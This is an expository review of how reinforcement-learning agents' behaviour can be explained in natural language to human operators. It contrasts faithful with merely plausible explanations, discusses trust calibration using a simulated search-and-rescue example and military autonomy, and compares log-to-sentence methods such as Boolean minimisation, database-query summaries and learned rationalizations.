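# Natural-Language Explanations of Reinforcement-Learning Agents and Human Trust

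## What would it mean to explain a reinforcement-learning agent, or to trust one?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation to collect as much reward as it can. RL programs have beaten professional players at board games and video games, and researchers also apply the method to driving and power grid control. The trained system, called an agent, usually stores what it has learned in a neural network that the people supervising it cannot read. A natural-language explanation is a short text about what the agent is doing and why, typically written for an operator, someone who supervises the agent or works beside it and may overrule it.

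A good natural-language explanation gives the reason that drove the agent's action and helps the operator make better decisions about when to step in. An explanation can meet either criterion without meeting the other, though people easily confuse the two.

### An engineer, a medic and some rubble

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested their explanations on a simulated search-and-rescue task that makes a convenient running example. The task takes place in twenty rooms arranged in a four-by-five grid. Some rooms contain victims, who may be hidden by rubble. An engineer robot can clear rubble and a medic robot can heal victims, but the medic cannot heal a buried victim until the engineer has cleared the rubble.

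In RL, the state is the information the agent can act on at a given moment. Here, that includes where both robots are, what rubble and which victims they have found so far, and which rooms they have visited. An action is a move available to the agent. For example, the engineer can step to a neighbouring room or clear the rubble in front of it. A reward is a number the environment returns after an action, such as 10 points (an invented figure) whenever the medic heals somebody. The policy is the learned rule that maps each state to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions. The behaviour log records the states the agent was in and the actions it took, sometimes with the rewards.

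An RL agent does not simply grab the nearest reward. In the standard formulation, which Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, set out, training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return. That is the average, over everything that might happen, of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9. If the engineer clears the rubble beside it and the medic heals one victim two steps later, that is worth 0.81 × 10, or 8.1. If the engineer explores first, and the delay lets the pair heal three victims ten steps from now, that is worth about 0.35 × 30, or 10.5. So an engineer that walks past rubble in plain view may be doing exactly what its training rewarded.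 It may also be making a mistake, and from outside the two look alike.

Some agents compute such a number, called the action value, for each available action and take the action with the highest value. Others learn the policy directly. Even when action values exist, an operator who reads "east 10.5, clear rubble 8.1" learns which action the agent ranked higher but not why.

Zhang and colleagues wrote the robots' policies by hand for these tests so that they would know the true strategy behind every step. A trained policy would produce the same kind of log, but no one would have a known strategy to check an explanation against.

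### Why the network and the log leave the question open

Qing and colleagues call it intractable to explain an agent by tracing each parameter in its network and then scaling that up to the whole. Experts have also had trouble explaining an agent's choices. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a 37th move that startled the commentators. According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021), even David Silver, a researcher at DeepMind, which built the program, reportedly had no idea why it chose the move until he had gone through its calculations.

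More recent work shows that the network can be interpreted, at least in part. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They found plans in the agent's internal activity, though nobody had programmed it to plan, and altering those plans changed its behaviour. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced the plans to particular channels of the network, each of which marks the squares where a box or the player will later move in a given direction. Wiping the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold planned paths cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

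This is good evidence that one can recover at least part of an RL agent's reasoning by examining its internals. But it took a lot of work for one family of networks playing one game on a small board, and 21 of the 96 channels still had no label. The result is also a map of intended pushes, while an operator working with a robot needs an explanation sooner and in words.

Many methods start from the log because it is much easier to get and easier to read. But different policies can produce the same log entry, so the log alone doesn't determine the answer. Suppose the engineer stands in a room at the edge of the grid, with rubble in view, and moves east. Zhang and colleagues describe two policies that produce this step. Under Search, the engineer visits every unexplored room before it clears anything, and the room to the east is unexplored. Under Rescue, it clears rubble as it finds it, and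 it is on its way to a different pile.

Waiting helps a little, since the two policies differ at the next step, but the operator loses time in which intervening would have done some good. More data does not help in general. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that several reward functions often fit data such as expert demonstrations equally well, even when the data are unlimited.

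Designers choose an agent's reward, but knowing the reward may not tell them what the agent is after. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which the only reward was for reaching a coin, and in every training level the coin sat at the far right. The agent learned to reach it reliably. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and still ran competently to the right-hand end. During training, the explanation "it is running right to get the coin" would have been false, even though it matched the whole log and the designers' intentions.

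Langosco and colleagues also questioned the explanation "it moves right". The agent might instead have been heading for the tall wall beside the coin, and they needed further experiments before they could favour one account over the other. When they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went after the coin far more often. The same ambiguity could easily arise in the rescue task. If an engineer agent trained only in buildings where every unexplored room contained rubble, its log would fit both "it explores" and "it goes to clear rubble".

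Explaining an RL agent therefore takes more than explaining a program that labels photographs. Dazeley and colleagues point out that such a program handles each case separately, while an RL agent's next state depends on what it did in the last one. They add that people who share a space with the agent may not know its aim. "It went east because it detected a doorway" describes the agent's reaction for an engineer, but an operator will usually want to know its purpose too.

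### Kinds of explanation

Explanations differ in how much behaviour they cover. A local explanation covers one decision, such as "The engineer went east just now because the room to the east is unexplored." A policy summary describes the agent's general behaviour, such as "The engineer visits every room before it clears any rubble." The local explanation helps an operator decide whether to intervene now. The policy summary lets her predict what the robot will do in rooms it has not reached, but it may omit an exception that matters to her current decision.

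Explanations also differ in their source. If the engineer's policy were a short list of readable rules, a person could find the reason for a decision in the rules. This is rarely possible with a neural network, so most explanations of RL agents are post-hoc, meaning that something other than the decision process produces them afterward.

Explanation methods commonly use a surrogate model, a simple, readable model trained to imitate the agent's policy. Zhang and colleagues use a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests ("is the room to the east unexplored?") that ends in an action. A program can then turn the tests into sentences, with or without a large language model. Researchers usually score a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of the agent's decisions that it reproduces.

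A tree can have high fidelity and still give the wrong reason for an action. Two trees could both predict "east" for our engineer, one because it tests for unexplored rooms and the other because it tests for rubble further along. If the two tests give the same result in every logged state, both trees score perfectly, though at most one gives the right reason.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

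The standard terms for this problem come from research on language-processing systems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led to the decision. Suppose the engineer follows the Search policy. Then a faithful sentence about its step would be:

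> The engineer went east because that room is unexplored, and it visits every room before clearing rubble.

And a sentence that is merely plausible would be:

> The engineer went east to reach another pile of rubble, which may be hiding a victim.

Most people would probably find the sentence about the hidden victim more convincing, since it describes what a sensible rescuer would do. It would also have been the faithful one if the engineer had followed the Rescue policy. Readers cannot tell from the wording that it is unfaithful.

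Hallucination is a related fault, here meaning a false statement about the agent or its surroundings, such as a mention of rubble in an empty room. An operator with a map can catch this error, but a false reason for the agent's action is harder to catch when it is built from true facts about the building, because each fact is correct.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. In their example, a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and a judge mistakes the accompanying explanation for the program's actual reasoning. They also reject using people's opinions of an explanation to test its faithfulness, because people who could already see how the model reasons would not need the explanation. They reject testing it by whether the people who use the explanation perform better, too.

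To show why, they imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the answers with highlighted words, and their results would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. The logic seems right to me, and it implies that when explanations help people in an experiment, the help is real but isn't evidence that the explanations were true.

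*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a 2026 paper on machine-written descriptions of language models, argues that a check should be able to refute the explanation, since a check that cannot fail would pass any explanation. The engineer could mark the eastern room as already explored, leave everything else unchanged, and run the policy again. If the robot still goes east, that is evidence against the sentence about exploring.

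No single test can establish whether an explanation is faithful, because nobody can observe the agent's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes existing measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models, and treats validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had already suggested giving up the yes-or-no verdict. Any explanation simplifies, so it will fail somewhere, and a more useful judgment is how faithful it is, for which agent and in which situations.

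Zhang and colleagues accept that post-hoc methods, including their own, are not guaranteed to show the actual decision process. They argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough for its purpose, much as people predict a pet's behaviour with a rough idea of its mind. This defence is fair if the purpose is to guess the engineer's next move in a familiar building. It is weaker if the operator means to rely on the stated reason somewhere new, which is where the coin-seeking agent went wrong.

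### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance, though everyday speech uses "trust" for both. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which for our operator means following the engineer, leaving it alone or overruling it. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator who doubts the engineer may still let it walk past the rubble because she is busy with the medic, or because she has even less confidence in her own judgement.

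More trust is not always better. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's abilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. As an example of overtrust, Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Distrust led operators in some paper mills to reject automated controllers and lose part of the controllers' benefit.

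A person's trust can also be right on average but of little use. Lee and See therefore distinguish resolution, which is how finely trust follows changes in ability, from specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. For an operator, calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the agent is in the situation at hand. The corresponding behaviour, appropriate reliance, is following the agent when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is overreliance.

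With these definitions it is easy to construct a case in which trust rises and reliance gets worse. Suppose the engineer passes visible rubble 100 times, and that this is the right decision 70 times and the wrong one 30 times. An operator without explanations is wary and overrules it 30 times. Then she starts to receive fluent, plausible sentences about each step, finds them sensible, and overrules it only 5 times. The numbers are invented:

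| What happens | Without explanations | With plausible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer right, operator follows | 60 | 69 |
| Engineer right, operator overrules | 10 | 1 |
| Engineer wrong, operator overrules | 20 | 4 |
| Engineer wrong, operator follows | 10 | 26 |
| Appropriate reliance, out of 100 | 80 | 73 |

She now interferes less when the robot is right, but she also lets through 26 of its 30 mistakes, up from 10, and does worse overall. Her answers to a questionnaire would still look like a success, because she trusts the robot more.

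A faithful policy summary could have the opposite effect. Suppose she reads that the engineer robot visits every room before it clears any rubble, and then hears over the radio that somebody is trapped under the pile it has just passed. The robot's state holds no record of the radio call, so it will keep exploring. She now knows she has to overrule it, and she may well trust it a little less.

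## Why might a few sentences help an operator trust an agent sooner?

Operators usually come to trust a machine by watching it work, and a convincing track record takes a long time to build. Suppose the operator wants 95% confidence that the engineer robot makes a bad decision less than 1% of the time. If its true failure rate were exactly 1%, and each decision were an independent trial, the chance of n decisions in a row without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. That chance first drops below 5% at n = 299:

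0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

After 299 clean decisions, she can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more, accepting a 5% risk that an agent that bad passed by chance. Lowering the limit to 0.1% raises the requirement to about 3,000 clean decisions. At the 1% limit, a single failure along the way raises the total from 299 to 473. Even an agent that fails in 0.5% of its decisions, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 without a failure.

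Even these figures are optimistic. If the engineer misreads a half-blocked doorway, it will probably misread it at the next step as well, so 299 decisions from ten missions provide less evidence than 299 independent tests. A clean record in buildings with little rubble is also weak evidence of how it will perform in buildings with a lot. The operator also has to recognise failures, and when the engineer walks past rubble, she may not learn whether that was a mistake until the mission ends.

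Distrust can stop an agent from building a track record. Lee and See point out that an operator can observe a controller that carries out actions, such as one that runs a pump, only by letting it run. If she distrusts it and takes over, she sees none of its decisions and has no reason to change her mind. They cite research in which a system that began unreliable continued to receive less trust and less use after its reliability improved. A few sentences at the start are one way to shape an operator's first impression, which can persist after the facts behind it have changed.

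### Crews without a track record

The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), semiautonomous aircraft meant to fly with crewed fighters, and hopes eventually to field 1,000 of them. In Military Times' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026), the former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall argues that operators have to build trust over time. He favours simulators with people in the cockpit, because they allow more trials than flying.

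Simulation is a strong alternative to explanation, since a simulator might produce 299 decisions in an afternoon. But a simulated record is informative about the field only to the extent that the simulator resembles it. The video-game agent that ran past the coin had an excellent record in its training levels, and more trials on those levels would only have strengthened observers' false belief about its goal. Updating an agent also weakens its record. Kendall recalled that the testers of an AI-modified F-16 would run a million simulations overnight to adjust its software, then fly it again the next day. Strictly speaking, the flights before each update were evidence about a different policy.

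In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, an article for the national-security site War on the Rocks, test pilot Search (2026) describes flights in which a single keystroke turned him from the pilot into the supervisor of an autonomous agent. On the software's first live flight in one of these aircraft, the agent only had to hold an altitude and an airspeed inside an area on the map. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search commanded a pre-planned heading to reduce the risk of a midair collision. An expert was on call that day, and Search does not expect combat missions to offer such controlled conditions.

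His difficulty is that a surprising action may be a good one. If one corner of a patrol area closes, for example, an agent may cut the corner to cover more ground instead of following the new boundary. A pilot used to scripted software would take this for a fault. Search complains that no current guidance teaches operators to judge whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken", and he expects crews under stress to reject whatever they do not understand. A sentence giving the reason for the shortcut would help them make that judgment, provided the reason was true.

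Search himself asks instead for a manual for supervising agents that classifies tasks by how hard they are for the agent and expresses risk as a probability. Other recent proposals also lean towards training and practice. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that getting leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield*, a column addressed to buyers and investors, recommends aircraft cheap enough for the "thousands of training iterations required to build trust". These articles are good evidence that armed forces and their suppliers want trust in agents, but not that explanatory sentences produce it.

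The demand for speed also limits the form an explanation could take. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) quotes a panel on defence against drones at which Michael Hiatt, technology chief of the weapons company Epirus, called trust crucial when crews have only seconds to respond. Hiatt has a commercial interest, but the time pressure is real, and crews could not read a paragraph in those seconds. A policy summary would have to reach them beforehand, during training or a briefing.

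Operators of remote vehicles have more time to read but can see less. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explain Yourself*, note that people typically trust a distant robot less than one beside them. They built MIRIAM, a chat interface for underwater vehicles, with the software company SeeByte and British defence money. An operator who sees a vehicle spiralling upward can type a question and learn that it may be getting a GPS fix or moving to a safe depth. If she asks again later in the mission, she gets a single answer with high confidence.

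### What the operator learns from a sentence

Lee and See name three kinds of information on which people base trust in automation. Performance is what the system does and has done, and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

Only performance has to wait for a track record. Suppose that on her first day the operator reads:

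> The engineer visits every room before it clears any rubble, so that the team finds all the victims first.

She learns something about process from the first half, and can ask whether a full search makes sense given the number of rooms in the building and the time available. The second half concerns purpose, which she can compare with her own goal. She still doesn't know how often the engineer fails, but she has two of the three kinds of information before it takes a step.

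Some evidence suggests that operators use information about purpose early. Lee and See cite a 1996 study by Muir and Moray in which operators who had a written description of the automation's purpose began with high trust in that purpose. A record of performance shaped trust later. Lee and See conclude that trust follows whatever information is available and does not pass through fixed stages.

Knowing how the agent works should also make trust steadier. In research that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large constant one, and people kept using faulty automation if they knew about the fault in advance. An operator who expects the engineer to pass visible rubble will not count each pass as a failure, and one who reads that the engineer ignores radio calls can plan around that.

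However, this step of the argument assumes that describing the designers' intentions also describes the machine. That assumption held better for the machines Lee and See had in mind, such as an automatic pump controller, which has the purpose its designers gave it. An RL agent may have learned to pursue something else, as the coin-seeking agent did. A developer who writes "it searches for victims" may be describing the reward he chose, but the operator will take it as a description of what the agent learned to do.

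Text written by an outside observer has a similar weakness. In MIRIAM, the reasons come from an expert who watched videos of missions and talked through the vehicle's behaviour. One answer is that the vehicle is doing a GPS fix "to improve the quality of the data gathered". The expert is probably right about that, because the vehicle's manoeuvres are scripted. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues say the method would work equally well for a complex learned model, but there the expert would be guessing at someone else's aim, or at an aim nobody chose.

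Suppose, to invent a figure, that reading the sentence justifies as much confidence as 100 clean decisions. The operator then needs 199 more clean decisions instead of 299. The right figure depends on whether agents described this way fail less often. If a developer attaches the same sentence to every version of the engineer, including versions that wander about, it is no evidence of reliability, however reassuring the operator finds it.

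### Words instead of numbers

The argument also depends on the operator taking in the information quickly. Ordinary language has an advantage because she learned to read it long before she worked with the robot. To use a table of action values or a diagram of a decision tree, she first has to learn what the numbers and branches mean. Many people struggle with much simpler numbers. In a German-American study, about 30% of participants could not pick the biggest risk out of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

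Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser (2016) cite that result in *Natural Language Generation enhances human decision-making with uncertain information* and then directly compare words with charts. They recruited 442 people through social media to play an online weather game. Each player read forecasts for two places over four weeks, decided where to send an ice-cream seller, and rated their confidence in the choice. The game then drew the actual weather from the forecast probabilities, and players won or lost money based on their choice and confidence.

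Some players saw only graphs, some only computer-written text, and some both. One version of the text followed World Meteorological Organisation guidelines and described a 30% chance of rain as "possible - less likely than not". The other imitated broadcasters and described the same forecast as "Mainly dry with sunny spells". The two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on scores.

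| Forecast format | Average score, all players | Average confidence, all players | Average score, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs only | 81 | 78.5% | 61 |
| Text only | 101 | 66% | 114 |
| Text and graphs | 118 | 83.7% | 118 |

Players with text scored about 25% higher on average than players with graphs alone, and players with both scored 44% higher. The study offers only modest support for words, though, because the gain came largely from women, while men scored about the same in every format. Among all players, Gkatzia and colleagues report a significance test for the advantage of text and graphs together over graphs alone (p = 0.03), but not for text alone over graphs alone. A forecast is also easier to put into words than a policy, because the programs that wrote the text started from known probabilities, whereas the reason for an agent's action is in dispute.

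Readers of text alone made better choices than readers of graphs but felt less sure of them. Confidence in one's own choice is different from trust in an agent, so this doesn't refute the argument that words can build trust quickly, but it does show that an explanation can improve people's decisions without making them more confident. Two years later, informal feedback from users of Chiyah Garcia and colleagues' underwater system suggested that phrases such as "it is likely" might lower confidence in the reporting system. If that holds up, developers who want operators to trust a system quickly have a reason to leave out the doubts that operators most need to know about.

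### When the trust arrives before the evidence

Words can change people's trust quickly, even when they are false. People respond more slowly to a warning system after false alarms. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this slowdown, although the system was as unreliable as before.

Familiar wording can have a similar effect even when nothing stated is false. A fluent sentence about rubble and victims resembles what a competent rescuer would say, so the reader may assume the robot has a rescuer's judgment. Lee and See report that trust in websites often depends on surface features with no obvious link to what the site can do, and that pilots became more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. They also warn that people may attribute human characteristics to a machine that converses like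 a person, and so expect too much of it. An explanation that is easy to read can therefore lead an operator to misjudge the robot sooner, even though it also speeds up understanding.

People may not need much encouragement to trust an agent. In Military Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026), Kendall describes flying in the AI-controlled F-16 and concluding that it was already as good as the Air Force's best pilots, at least at the manoeuvre he saw. He may be right, but he also insists on being confident before handing decisions to a machine, and one flight falls far short of 299 decisions, let alone the variety of situations a pilot meets.

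This matters because an operator can usually spot a bad agent fairly quickly by watching it, though confirming that an agent is good takes longer. Suppose the robot engineer fails in 5% of its decisions. An operator who watches 59 independent decisions has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If a persuasive sentence leads her to stop after 10, she saves time, but there is a 60% chance that she has seen no failures and now trusts a faulty robot. According to Lee and See, people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults.

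The operator can also use the sentence to decide what to watch. If she reads that the engineer visits every room before clearing rubble, and then sees it clear a pile while rooms remain unexplored, she knows from a single decision that the description is wrong. Without the description, she would have had no reason to find that step odd. She still needs to watch hundreds of decisions to establish that the rule almost always holds, and a sentence with the right rule and the wrong reason would pass this check in any familiar building. But she can discard a badly wrong description within minutes, and this saves time whether or not she believed it.

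## How can a behaviour log be turned into sentences without a large language model?

Researchers developed two ways to turn a behaviour log into sentences before large language models became a common tool for this. One reduces the log to a logical condition and puts the condition into a sentence template. The other trains a neural network on what people say while doing the agent's task.

### Autonomous Policy Explanation

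*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) develops the logical method for robots that work alongside people. Hayes and Shah point out that reading a robot's control code may teach a co-worker nothing useful about its behaviour, particularly when statistical methods produced the code. Their method, Autonomous Policy Explanation, is based on which actions the controller takes in which states, so it works for very different controllers. They demonstrated it on conditional rules and on RL agents that store their action values in a table or use a neural network.

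A co-worker can ask "When do you move on?" or "What do you do when rubble is visible?" To answer, the program needs predicates, which are yes-or-no tests of the state, each with a phrase attached. Somebody has to write them in advance. Suppose a developer gives the engineer robot three: rubble is visible (R), a room is unexplored (U) and a victim is visible (V). Suppose also that "moving on" means leaving a room without clearing anything, and that the robot did so in four logged states:

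| Rubble visible | A room unexplored | Victim visible |
|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no |
| yes | yes | yes |

The program could list all four combinations, but nobody would want to read the list. Instead it applies Boolean minimisation, which looks for the shortest logical expression that is true in exactly these rows. If two rows differ in a single predicate, that predicate makes no difference between them and the program can drop it. The first two rows differ only in V, and so do the last two. Writing ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", they merge into

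(¬R ∧ U) ∨ (R ∧ U)

These two differ only in R, so they merge again and leave U. The template "I [action] when [condition]" then gives:

> I move on when a room is unexplored.

To answer the question about rubble, the program instead selects the logged states in which rubble is visible and reports what the robot did in them.

If the predicates are computed correctly, the sentence is true of the log, and anyone who doubts it can look up the rows. This is an advantage over freer kinds of writing. The word "I" is misleading, though, because a separate program, not the robot, summarised the log.

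### Where the Boolean method breaks down

The computation needed for minimisation grows quickly with the number of predicates. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the complexity of the usual algorithm, Quine-McCluskey, as 3ⁿ/n for n predicates. That is 9 for the three predicates above, about 5,900 for ten and about 174 million for twenty. The number of predicates also grows quickly, because each is a yes-or-no test and sorting one measurement into low, medium and high takes three. An agent with five measurements would need fifteen, for which the formula gives nearly a million.

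A more awkward problem is that minimisation gives a state that occurred once the same weight as one that occurred a thousand times. If the robot also moves on once when every room has been explored and it can see neither rubble nor a victim, the answer becomes "I move on when a room is unexplored, or when neither rubble nor a victim is visible." This is still true, but the reader cannot tell that the second half is based on a single step.

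With enough odd steps, the robot will have moved on at least once in all eight combinations of the three predicates. Every predicate then drops out and no condition is left. Terra and colleagues ran into this in two of their four test environments, CartPole (where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart) and MountainCar (where it rocks a weak car back and forth until it can climb a hill). They logged about 10,000 steps in each, and Autonomous Policy Explanation produced no explanation. MountainCar has only two measurements, position and speed, so splitting each into "high" and "low" gives four combinations for the agent to visit.

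A missing predicate can cause the same failure. If the developer had forgotten to define "a room is unexplored", the four rows in the table would cover every combination of rubble and victim. The program would then find no condition for moving on, even though the robot's behaviour would be as regular as before.

Gaps in the log cause a different problem. Suppose the robot has never been in a room with both rubble and a victim in view while another room was unexplored. The three remaining rows reduce to "I move on when a room is unexplored and either no rubble or no victim is visible." An operator would reasonably conclude that the robot stops when it sees both, although the log has no record of that situation. If the programmer lets the algorithm treat unlogged combinations as free, it returns the shorter sentence about unexplored rooms, but that sentence includes a guess about the missing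 case. The operator can't tell from either sentence which choice the programmer made.

Finally, the program minimises the condition for each action separately, so two actions can end up with the same condition. If the engineer sometimes moves on and sometimes clears rubble while a room is unexplored, the operator may get the answer "when a room is unexplored" both when she asks when it moves on and when she asks when it clears rubble. Both answers are true of the log, but she can't use them to predict which action the engineer will take next.

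### Thresholds, clusters and a database query

Terra and colleagues propose a replacement that keeps the template and changes nearly everything before it. They store the log in a database. When the operator types a question, a language model translates it into a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. For "When do you move on?" the query might be:

`SELECT * FROM log WHERE action = 'move on'`

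The language model only translates the operator's question into an SQL query. An ordinary program summarises the rows the query returns, and a template turns the summary into a sentence. If the model mistranslated the question, the operator would get a correct answer to a different question, but anyone who knows SQL could spot the error by reading the query.

The team also tried giving the rows to three language models (two versions of DeepSeek and one of Mixtral) and asking for the text directly. The models left out some of the information and presented some of the rest badly. All three are small by current standards, so this is weak evidence about how stronger models would perform, but it explains why the team did not have the language model process the numbers.

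The summary starts by turning measurements into words such as "low", which requires thresholds. An expert can set them, or the program can use a statistic such as the median. The median works poorly when it groups together situations in which the agent acts differently. Suppose a log of 20 decisions by an engineer robot records how many rooms are unexplored. In 15 of them, between 1 and 15 rooms remain, a different number each time, and the robot moves on. In the other 5, no rooms remain and it clears rubble. The median is 5.5, so "low" covers ten decisions, five to clear rubble and five to move on. A summary based on that threshold would miss the robot's rule, which is to clear rubble only when no rooms remain.

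Terra and colleagues therefore train a very small decision tree for each measurement, which tries to predict the action from that measurement alone. The tree picks the threshold that leaves each side as uniform as possible. The usual yardstick is Gini impurity, the chance that two decisions drawn at random from a group (putting the first back before drawing the second) are different actions:

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

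where each p is the share of decisions in the group that go to one action. In the example, the log as a whole has an impurity of 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²), or 0.375. Splitting at the median brings the average down to 0.25. Splitting between 0 and 1 brings it to zero, because all the decisions to clear are on one side and all the decisions to move on are on the other. With more leaves, the same kind of tree gives several thresholds, and the template can then use levels from "very low" to "very high".

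The resulting words can still mislead. In this example, a "low" number of unexplored rooms means none, but an operator could easily take it to mean three or four. Terra and colleagues raise a similar worry about mobile networks, where an expert may call signal quality high above 13 decibels while a threshold of 10 separates the data better. The program's threshold may describe the agent more accurately but use "high" in a way the expert would not accept.

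Next, the program groups similar states with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm that puts each state with the group whose average is nearest. Within each group it counts how often each combination of levels occurs and keeps the commonest ones until they make up a set share of the group. Any predicate that has the same value in all the kept combinations goes into the sentence, and the rest drop out. Suppose the engineer moved on 100 times and all 100 states fall into one group:

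| Rubble visible | A room unexplored | Victim visible | Times the engineer moved on |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no | 40 |
| yes | yes | no | 35 |
| no | yes | yes | 15 |
| yes | yes | yes | 8 |
| no | no | no | 2 |

If the program keeps 90% of the group, it keeps the first three rows, and the only value they share is that a room is unexplored. This is the sentence the Boolean method gave, and the two odd steps at the bottom no longer disturb it. If the program keeps everything, the five rows have nothing in common and no condition survives. If it keeps 70%, the first two rows are enough, and they share two values:

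> I move on when a room is unexplored and no victim is visible.

An operator would take this to mean that the robot stops for victims, although it moved on 23 times with a victim in view. Terra and colleagues chose 70% after testing because it gave the best average match with their agents' actions. That may well be the right setting for their environments, but the example shows how much a sentence can depend on a number the reader never sees. It also shows that rare cases are the first to be left out, and these are often the ones in which an operator most needs to step in.

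The method clearly needs less computation, since the work now grows in proportion to the number of predicates. It also produced explanations for CartPole and MountainCar. For LunarLander, a game of landing a spacecraft, it needed about 24 conditions on average, compared with 57 for Autonomous Policy Explanation. But with two levels per measurement, it gave the same condition for different actions slightly more often than the older method in LunarLander, and clearly more often in a simulated mobile network, where the older method had no overlaps. Across the four environments, the average number of shared conditions fell from 2.9 with two levels to 0.3 with seven. At six levels, an extra step that moves the thresholds of conflicting conditions reduced the number further.

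In the mobile network, RL agents tilt the antennas of seven base stations up or down by one degree at a time. When a user asks "When will you uptilt?", the system answers in the first person with a list of alternative conditions, each followed by a percentage. The first condition requires interference below medium, signal quality and signal strength between low and medium, low throughput and a tilt between low and medium (19.31%). The next has a different set of five requirements (4.22%). With six levels, it took about 20 such conditions to describe the agent. A network engineer who has time could check a recommended tilt against them before carrying it out, as Terra and colleagues suggest, but there are too many to keep in mind while supervising a robot. Terra and colleagues also converted the conditions back into rules to test how closely these matched each agent, and the match was far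 from complete.

### Learning from what people say

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) define rationalization as explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it. They aim to produce the kind of answer a person would give if asked why she stepped left in a game, rather than a condition with five parts. They start from the premise that people often lack conscious access to the reasons for what they do and make up a plausible account when asked, and that other people accept such accounts as some insight into the speaker's mind. They state that a rationalization need not reflect how the agent decided.

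The team used Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog must cross a road full of cars and then a river by jumping between logs. Twelve people played it while thinking aloud, then matched their remarks to particular moves, which produced 225 pairs of a move and a reason. The team used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that produces similar sentences depending on the state and the move. They then used it to label every possible move on a map, which gave them known right answers for scoring the network's sentences.

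The network they trained on these labels was an encoder-decoder, a design borrowed from machine translation. The encoder condenses the input into a list of numbers, and the decoder writes an English sentence from those numbers one word at a time. Each input was a log entry containing the state before a move, the move itself and the state after it.

On moves held back from training, the network's sentence matched the right grammar rule 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map. Always using the most common rule would have scored 20% at best. This is a good result for the translation, but a sentence counted as correct if the grammar would have produced it, and the grammar came from human players. The test therefore could not show whether a sentence was accurate about the agent.

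Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, trained on human speech instead of using a grammar. Sixty people played a version of Frogger that paused for ten seconds after each move and recorded them explaining it. Software transcribed each explanation, and players could correct the text immediately and again at the end. This produced more than 2,000 explained moves but took about 36 minutes per player, or about 36 hours in total, for one small game. The method also relies on natural pauses in the game, and the team acknowledges that it is unclear how to collect explanations of continuous movement, such as driving, without getting in the player's way.

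The network had two versions. The focused-view version received only a window of seven by seven squares around the frog, which was all that an RL agent needed to learn the game well. The complete-view version received the whole board, with a fifth of the squares blanked out at random to keep it from learning accidental patterns. Their explanations of the same move could differ considerably. For one move to the right, the focused-view version's explanation was that there were cars to the left and in front, while the complete-view version's was that a more central position left more time to react to a car from either side.

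The two sentences describe the same move and differ only because each network received a different amount of the board. An agent that sees only the small window cannot be acting on a log at the far side of the screen, but a complete-view rationale can still give that log as the agent's reason. This could mislead an operator, and the error is hard to notice because the log really is there. Raters tended to prefer the complete-view rationales, but the moves being explained came from human players, so the ratings could not show whether the reasons fitted a trained agent.

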